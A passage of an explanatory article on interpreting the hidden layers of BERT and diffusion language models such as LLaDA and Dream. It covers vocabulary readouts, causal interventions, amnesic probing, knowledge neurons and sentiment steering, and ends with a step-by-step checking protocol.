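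Goel and colleagues offer a possible reason for this late change of format. Neighbouring layers in LLaDA had similarities above 0.95 from layer 1 to layer 13, and the largest changes came in layers 24 to 31, around the jump in agreement. Hidden states also grew much longer in roughly the last third of the layers, so what late layers add can outweigh what was there before. This doesn't explain Dream as easily, because its similarities followed those of Qwen2.5, with sizeable changes from the first few layers on, yet its agreement still jumped late.

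#### Where a fact sits in the meantime

Another way to locate the answer is to test which hidden states can bring it about, without projecting any of them onto the vocabulary. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, did this for simple facts. Applied to the Alabama sentence, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on "The capital of Alabama is [MASK]." and save the hidden states.
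2. Mask "Alabama" too, so that the model can no longer know the answer.
3. Run the model on this sentence, but replace one hidden state with the saved one.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability of "Montgomery" returns.

The result is the indirect effect,

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{restored}} - p_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{p_{\mathrm{clean}} - p_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}$$

If "Montgomery" has a probability of 80% in the original sentence, 5% after masking "Alabama" and 65% with the restored state, the indirect effect is 0.8.

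In LLaDA, restoring the subject's hidden states had an effect of 0.7 to 0.9 from layer 1 to about layer 24, while restoring the state at the masked position had almost no effect. Between layers 25 and 28, the subject's effect fell and the masked position's rose. In the last few layers, restoring the state at the masked position recovered nearly all of the lost probability. Dream showed the same pattern, with the masked position having the larger effect only in the last few layers.

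This agrees closely with the jump at layer 26, and it doesn't depend on whether the output layer can decode the vectors. So for facts of this kind, the answer's late arrival seems to be part of the explanation. However, the measured effect would also be near zero if the restored state at the masked position already contained the answer but the remaining layers overwrote it, because those layers keep receiving information from a sentence without "Alabama".

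Guo and colleagues believe that LLaDA retrieves the fact much earlier, at the position of the subject. The first layer's attention brings in the wording of the relation, such as "capital of", and the next eight feed-forward networks retrieve the fact. Restoring the output of just these parts at the subject recovered 94% of the effect. However, that output also carries the information that the subject is Alabama, so later layers could still be the ones retrieving the fact. In either case, a readout at the masked position would miss an answer represented at another word.

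#### Digits that settle sooner

Not every word waits for the jump. *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports readouts at masked positions only, which avoids the problem with visible tokens. The researchers took 2,000 worked arithmetic problems and masked the digits of the final answer along with 4 to 32 digits of the calculation. For each answer digit, they counted how many layers in a row, ending with the last, had the same top token:

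$$K = \max\{k : \hat{x}^{l} = \hat{x}^{L}\ \text{for all}\ l \text{ from } L-k+1 \text{ to } L\}$$

where $\hat{x}^{l}$ is the top token at layer $l$ and $L$ is the last layer. They examined only the upper half of each network, so $K$ can't show whether a digit settled before that.

Some of Dream's predictions had stayed the same for ten layers or more, so they had settled by layer 19 at the latest, before the jump at layer 22. Digits are an easy case, with only ten candidates and most of the calculation visible, but they show that the jump describes an average over many kinds of token and not a fixed layer where every prediction settles.

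The number of layers for which the top token has held also helps predict whether it is right. Among digits to which Dream's last layer gave a probability of 60% to 70%, 26.5% were wrong if the top token had held for at least two layers, compared with 4.6% if it had held for at least ten. Among less confident predictions that had held for five to eight layers, the error rate rose from 4.6% to 23.7% as the fall in probability before the last layer grew, even though the top token stayed the same. Digits to which the last layer gave a probability above 95% were usually right, however recently they had become the top token.

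### Sentiment and topic are detectable sooner

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah also trained linear classifiers to recognise whether a film review was positive or negative. They masked half of each review, averaged the hidden states over all positions and tested the classifiers at several layers:

| Model | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Middle | Highest accuracy | Jump in word agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
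| Dream | 88.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% (layer 13) | 98.2% (layer 17) | layer 22 |
| LLaDA | 86.4% | 91.4% | 95.5% (layer 14) | 98.1% (layer 23) | layer 26 |

The curve for news article topics was similar but peaked later, at layer 23 in Dream and layer 28 in LLaDA. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah infer that the layers before the jump encode abstract meaning but not yet specific words, which would make them suitable places to steer the model.

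The comparison is imperfect because the classifier would probably detect the sentiment first even if the model developed the sentiment and the word at the same depth. The classifier already has most of its accuracy at layer 0, where the model has done little or no computation, because half of the review is visible and a word like "terrible" reveals the sentiment. The later layers add only 10 to 12 percentage points. The classifier also chooses between just two options, uses an average over the whole text, and has its own training, whereas the readout has to pick one of more than 100,000 tokens at a single position with an output layer fitted only to the last layer.

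The accuracies may also be somewhat too high. Each review appears in the data three times, with different words masked. If copies of the same review were in both the training and test data, a classifier could do well partly by recognising the review. A closer comparison would train two classifiers on hidden states at single masked positions, one to predict the sentiment of the missing word and one to predict the word itself.

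In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) provide evidence about early layers without using classifiers or readouts. They estimated how much each connection inside Dream and Qwen2.5 contributed to a correct answer, kept the 1,000 strongest, and averaged the layers of the parts they connect, weighted by contribution. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the average layer was 16.5 in Qwen2.5 and 4.8 in Dream. On sentences where the answer is a name mentioned earlier, it was 17.5 in Qwen2.5 and 20.4 in Dream.

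In Dream, the strongest contributions to a Countdown answer come from layers far below the one where words typically become readable, but the two depths are close for a repeated name. Kong and colleagues estimated these contributions from gradients, and only for problems that both models solved, about a fifth of the Countdown set. The contributions may not come from such early layers, on average, for problems that Dream gets wrong.

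## Does the model use the words that the readout shows?

Suppose that after layer 8, "Montgomery" ranks first in BERT's readout at the [MASK] position in "The capital of Alabama is [MASK]." This shows that the word can be decoded from the hidden state, but layers 9 to 12 may not use that information, and BERT's final prediction may be a different word.

The words decodable from a hidden state, the information the model uses, and the answer it outputs can all differ. For Rocky Balboa's birthplace, "Philadelphia" was decodable at layer 10 but wasn't BERT's answer. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, LLaDA relied on hidden states at the subject of a sentence, at layers where those at the masked position had almost no effect. To find out what a model uses, one has to change a hidden state and see how the output changes.

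Trained classifiers have the same limitation as readouts. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount that researchers spent 2016 to 2019 cataloguing information they could find in neural networks, but caution that what one may conclude from its presence still needs careful thought.

### Four ways to intervene

One can remove a direction. If $v$ is a vector of length 1, the new hidden state is

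$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

In the three-word vocabulary used earlier, removing the direction (1, 0) from the vector (1, 0.5) leaves (0, 0.5), and the logit of "Paris" falls from 2 to 0. The removal is bound to change the readout at that layer, so the test is whether it also changes the output after the remaining layers have run.

One can also replace a hidden state with one from another text. *PatchLens* gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". Inserting the layer-20 state of "Tower" from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer to "Paris". The readout of that state ranked "France" first and "Paris" third, so the new answer was not the readout's top word. Replacement also copies everything else in the state, including content that no word on the list represents.

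The other two methods are suppressing neurons and adding a vector. Suppressing neurons means setting some of the numbers inside a feed-forward network to zero. Adding a vector $v$ changes the hidden state $h$ to $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Removal and suppression test whether the model needs some content, while replacement and addition test whether the content is enough to change what the model does.

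Removing a word can have a clear effect even if later layers don't use the word. Each layer adds to a running sum, so the word's direction can persist to the output layer and raise the word's score directly. If removing "red" makes "red" less likely, this may be the only reason. It would be better evidence that later layers use a word if removing "Mars" made "red" less likely, because they have to get from the planet to its colour.

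### Removing grammar from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed whole properties rather than single words. They trained a linear classifier to recognise a property, such as part of speech, from BERT-base's last hidden states. They then removed the directions the classifier used and trained a new one on what was left, repeating this until a classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they gave the reduced hidden states to the output layer and counted how often its top word was the original one. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

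These are the results for masked positions, with one token masked at a time:

| Property | Classifier accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words right, nothing removed | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 71.2% | 11.4% | 820 | 57.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 78.3% | 13.2% | 675 | 57.0% | 24.7% | 6.0% |
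| Part of speech, 12 classes | 84.4% | 31.8% | 240 | 57.0% | 54.6% | 33.3% |
| Type of name | 90.7% | 86.1% | 95 | 57.7% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 59.3% | 35 | 57.7% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| End of a phrase | 83.2% | 58.5% | 52 | 57.7% | 57.3% | 56.2% |

How well a property can be decoded is a poor guide to how much the output depends on it. The classifier for the start of a phrase beat always guessing the most common label by 26 points, but removing that information lowered BERT's word accuracy by less than one point. For types of names, such as person or place, the classifier beat that baseline by only 5 points, but removal lowered word accuracy by 9.

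The result for grammatical role doesn't show whether the model uses the words in the readout. The hidden states have only 768 dimensions, so removing 820 directions leaves no information about the text. The output layer then always predicts the same word, and the remaining 4.7% accuracy is presumably how often that word is correct.

The table for 12 parts of speech is the most convincing, because random removal did little damage there. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct part of speech back to the model as an extra input and retrained its output layer. Accuracy rose to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%, which suggests that removal hadn't destroyed much else that the output layer needed. But some of that gain comes from giving BERT the correct label, which it normally has to infer.

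Accuracy fell most for function words. It dropped from 78% to 4% for conjunctions and from 82% to 17% for determiners, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. In some sentences "and" became "rotate" and "a" became "final". So when the readout at a gap lists only determiners, BERT's output probably depends on the part of speech that the readout reflects. A list of nouns is weaker evidence of this.

#### Removing less

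Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with gentler methods. Mean projection takes the average hidden state of each class, subtracts the average of all other classes, and removes the resulting direction. It needs only one direction per class. The table gives word accuracy at visible positions, where BERT mostly copies its input:

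| What is removed | Grammatical role | Part of speech, 45 classes | Part of speech, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Property, original method | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| As many random directions | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Property, mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| As many random directions | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |

In this repetition, the original method failed its control for two of the three properties, because removing random directions did more damage than removing the property's directions. For those two properties it had removed 779 and 765 directions, the first more than the whole space contains and the second nearly all of it. With mean projection, removing the property did more damage than removing random directions in all three cases, but the losses were much smaller than the original method suggests. LEACE, which provably removes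 everything a linear classifier could use, gave still smaller losses of 4 to 23 points.

BERT's output does depend on part of speech, but the roughly 80-point drop for the 45 classes came largely from the method. Anyone who removes a theme from a hidden state by deleting every direction that seems related to it could have the same problem.

#### Which layers depend on it?

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers and then ran the remaining layers of BERT. At masked positions, removing the 12 parts of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although classifiers could recognise them accurately only in the upper layers. Removing phrase boundaries did more harm in layers 5 to 7 than at the last layer, where it hardly mattered. BERT may have finished using them by then.

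This fits Aoyama and Schneider's readouts, in which the expected layer for the correct part of speech was 3.68. Both experiments used masked positions in BERT-base and suggest that the model starts using the part of speech at about the layer where it becomes readable.

At visible positions, layer 11 mattered most for part of speech. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, classifiers could mostly recover it from later layers. This is unsurprising because the hidden state still contains the word itself, which usually reveals its part of speech. So even if removing information doesn't change the output, the model may still use that information, because later layers may have restored it.

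### Suppressing a few neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the parts of BERT-base that help it complete sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is [MASK]." The feed-forward network in each of the 12 layers has 3,072 inner neurons, or 36,864 in all. For each neuron they computed an attribution score,

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

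where $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation at the masked position and $P$ is the probability of the correct answer. They kept the neurons with high scores across most of a fact's different wordings, which left about four per fact.

In a test of 27,738 facts in 34 relations, setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect, and suppressing them lowered the probability by 1.5%.

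Some of this result follows from how the neurons were chosen. If only one neuron varies, the integral can be solved exactly:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$$

A neuron's score is how much the probability falls when that neuron is set to zero. Dai and colleagues used this score to choose which neurons to suppress, so the resulting drop in probability was expected. The more informative findings are that only about four neurons out of 36,864 have an effect this large, and that the same few matter across several wordings. A stricter control would choose the neurons using one set of wordings and suppress them in sentences with another.

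The neurons also seem fairly specific. Two facts from different relations shared an average of 0.09 neurons, compared with 1.23 for two facts from the same relation. The neurons shared within a relation may encode something like "a capital city belongs here" rather than the particular city.

Most of the neurons that Dai and colleagues identified were in the top layers, where Wallat and colleagues' readouts also became much better at recovering facts. The top layers may not store those facts, though. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a component can look decisive because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier layers. Some of the neurons could be passing on an answer that earlier layers had already computed.

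#### A changed probability is often not a changed answer

A relative fall of 29% lowers an answer's probability from, say, 40% to about 28%, which may still be the highest. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that editing such neurons mostly shifts probabilities and has little effect on which word the model ranks first.

Niu and colleagues also applied the method to grammar. In BERT, one neuron in layer 10 had high scores for "this" and "that", and one in layer 9 had high scores for "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons changed the probabilities of singular and plural words. They conclude that feed-forward networks store patterns of word use, which can look like facts or like grammar, and that it is an overstatement to call these patterns knowledge.

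The narrower finding is enough for a readout. If suppressing some neurons lowers the score of "Dublin" in both the readout and the output, the model uses something those neurons supply. That may be the fact itself, or only a tendency to predict "Dublin" near "Ireland".

### Steering a diffusion model at different depths

*Steering Without Breaking* compares where sentiment can be decoded in MDLM, the small diffusion model, with where it can be changed. MDLM has 12 layers, called blocks and counted from 0. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features that differ between positive and negative film reviews. They strengthened or weakened 50 of these features in each of three neighbouring blocks as the model generated text. They then used a separate classifier to assess 512 texts at each strength.

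| Blocks | Accuracy of decoding sentiment | Highest share of positive texts | Lowest share | Difference | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 82.7–84.0% | 76.0% | 1.8% | 74.2 points | 42–51 |
| 7–9 | 84.0–84.7% | 70.5% | 0.2% | 70.3 points | 40–49 |
| 8–10 | 84.0–84.7% | 63.3% | 1.2% | 62.1 points | 40–46 |
| 9–11 | 84.0–84.4% | 62.7% | 2.9% | 59.8 points | 40–43 |

Decoding worked best from block 8 on, but steering worked best in blocks 5 to 7. The researchers call this a stark dissociation and explain that a change in block 5 has more remaining blocks in which to grow.

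However, the decoding accuracies differ by only two points, so sentiment was about equally decodable throughout. Perplexity, measured with another language model, ranged more widely when the researchers steered the earlier blocks, so the same setting may also have disturbed the model more there. Comparing the blocks at equal perplexity would be fairer.

SEDD, which differs from MDLM mainly in its loss, showed the opposite pattern. Steering moved the share of positive texts by 38.8 percentage points in blocks 5 to 7 and by 90.8 in blocks 8 to 10. The number of remaining blocks therefore can't be the general explanation. The researchers attribute the difference to the loss, but they tested only one trained model of each kind, so it could also be due to chance variation in training.

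In LLaDA, steering layer 26 alone moved the share by 67 points and accounted for most of the effect. Layer 26 is also where words suddenly become readable, which is hard to reconcile with the study's suggestion that the layers before this jump are the natural place to steer sentiment. There seems to be no rule for inferring the best layer for an intervention from a readout or a classifier.

### Do the lens and the model depend on the same directions?

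A readout can also rely on parts of a hidden state that the model ignores, particularly if a learned translator comes first. Belrose and colleagues tested this for the tuned lens. They looked for the direction whose removal changes the lens's probabilities most, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. The influence of a direction $v$ on a function $f$ is

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\Vert\,f(r(h,v))\big)\right]$$

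where $r(h,v)$ is the hidden state after its component along $v$ has taken its average value. They then made the same change inside the model and measured its effect on the output.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the output. However, every direction tested had at least a small effect on the output, even those that barely affected the lens.

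In another test, they replaced the content along the ten most influential directions with content from an unrelated text, then checked whether the lens's probabilities and the model's output shifted in the same way. In Pythia 160M, the shifts were more similar in deeper layers, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the unchanged output layer.

These tests all used left-to-right models, so they don't show how well a translator would work for BERT or LLaDA. They also measure which directions matter on average over many texts, so a lens can pass them and still, for a particular text, list a word the model doesn't use. And the tuned lens is trained to imitate the model's output, so some agreement is expected, especially in late layers, where the lens has little left to predict.

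### Vectors that work but can't be read

The readout can also fail to show information that the model uses. *Steerable but Not Decodable* studied function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as giving the past tense of a verb. To make each vector, the study averaged hidden states over 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without examples. It tested 12 tasks on six left-to-right models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

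Some of these vectors gave over 90% accuracy when added to a hidden state, but projecting them onto the vocabulary gave tokens such as "deo", "aber", "aday" and "oman". Across the six models, on average only 0.3% to 3.5% of a vector's top 50 tokens were correct answers to any item in the task. Applying the study's simple translator first hardly helped. A plausible explanation is that the vectors encode an instruction, such as "give the past tense", rather than a word, and an instruction needn't resemble the words that result from it. In *Weight Patching*, Sun and colleagues similarly consider readouts of single tokens too narrow for instruction following.

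The study's other main result is less certain. In 10 of 72 combinations of model and task, steering worked although the correct answer was almost never among the top ten tokens at any layer. On the capitals task, for example, steering the base version of Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 88% of the time, while the best layer's readout contained the correct answer 5.6% of the time. But the readouts came from runs without steering, in which the model may not have been about to answer. A readout also had to contain the first token of the answer, whereas steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens.

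Even with steering, the readouts for capitals reached only 7.8%. If that figure includes the last layer, where the readout is the model's own prediction, then the steered model rarely started its reply with the capital, and much of the gap would come from looking for the answer one or two tokens too early.

A more powerful classifier, a small neural network, recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. In one of them, finding the first letter of a word with the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the readout reached 8% and the classifier 91%. The same type of classifier reached 35% when trained on shuffled answers, so most of the 91% reflected real information about the letter. For the colours of objects, the classifiers scored 82% to 88% on the real answers and 88% to 99% on shuffled ones, because they had only learned which colours are common. Without the shuffled answers as a control, the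 study would have reported six false successes.

### Seeing a theme that isn't there

People rarely use just the top word of a readout. They look down the list and decide what it is about, which is easy to do even when it isn't about anything. The lists in *Steering Without Breaking* are good examples. The researchers chose features that differ between two kinds of text, projected each feature's direction onto the vocabulary, and judged the results semantically coherent. Here are four of them, with the size of the difference in standard deviations:

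| Model | More active in | Difference | Top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | Sports news | 0.60 | midfield, Isles, winger, Trafford, Championship |
| MDLM | Sports news | 0.57 | dyl, anooga, rongh, ickets, Sorceress |
| SEDD | Negative reviews | 0.20 | disgusting, vile, despicable, crap, disgrace |
| Dream | Positive reviews | 0.36 | and, all, each, is, even |

The two MDLM features distinguish sports from business news about equally well, but only one has a readable list. Someone who knows that the second feature is about sport may read "ickets" as the end of "wickets", but it could equally be the end of "tickets" or "crickets". Both lists come from the bare matrix, which decodes MDLM's hidden states very badly, so the fragments may be weak evidence about the feature itself.

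The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) describes a similar illusion in BERT, where single neurons had seemed to have recognisable meanings. It gives three causes: peculiarities of the text collection, the tendency of neighbouring vectors in BERT to have similar meanings, and human labelling errors. The second cause also applies to word lists. If words with related meanings have similar embeddings, almost any direction that favours one of them will favour several, and the list will appear to have a theme.

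Explanations of this kind also do badly in tests. Niu and colleagues cite work that re-examined a language model's descriptions of neurons. Even the most confident descriptions were often wrong, and interventions based on them had little or no effect.

Finding a pattern in a readout is weak evidence if nearly everyone who looks finds one. In the workshop that preceded *PatchLens*, thirteen philosophy students used the logit lens on their own prompts, and nine of the ten who finished found signs of behaviour that might be interesting. One of them had written a list of male and female roles ending in "pilot:", and saw "steward" near the top of the readout in several layers. The student was rightly unsure how to draw any general conclusion from this.

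A blind test would measure the risk directly. Participants would see the word lists without being told where they came from, mixed with lists from random directions of the same length, and would try to match each list to its text. The false alarm rate would be the share of random lists for which they confidently name a theme.

### A checking protocol

For a readout such as "Montgomery" after layer 8, the following steps go from cheap to expensive:

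1. Use the full output layer, including the noise level if the model's output layer needs it, and check that the last layer's readout reproduces the model's own output.
2. Compare the list with one from a control vector, such as the average hidden state at masked positions in the same layer. If "Montgomery" ranks just as high there, the sentence didn't put it on the list.
3. Report masked and visible positions separately. A high score over all positions may consist mostly of copied words.
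4. If the list makes no sense, try a translator fitted at masked positions. Test it on sentences it wasn't trained on, and check how many different words it ever ranks first.
5. Intervene. For example, replace the hidden state at the gap with the one from "The capital of Texas is [MASK]." and see whether BERT answers "Austin". Then change only the direction that raises "Montgomery" in the readout, and compare the effect with that of random directions and of another city's direction. Report how often the top answer changes as well as how far its probability moves. If nothing changes, repeat the test at other layers and at the position of "Alabama" before concluding that BERT doesn't use the word.
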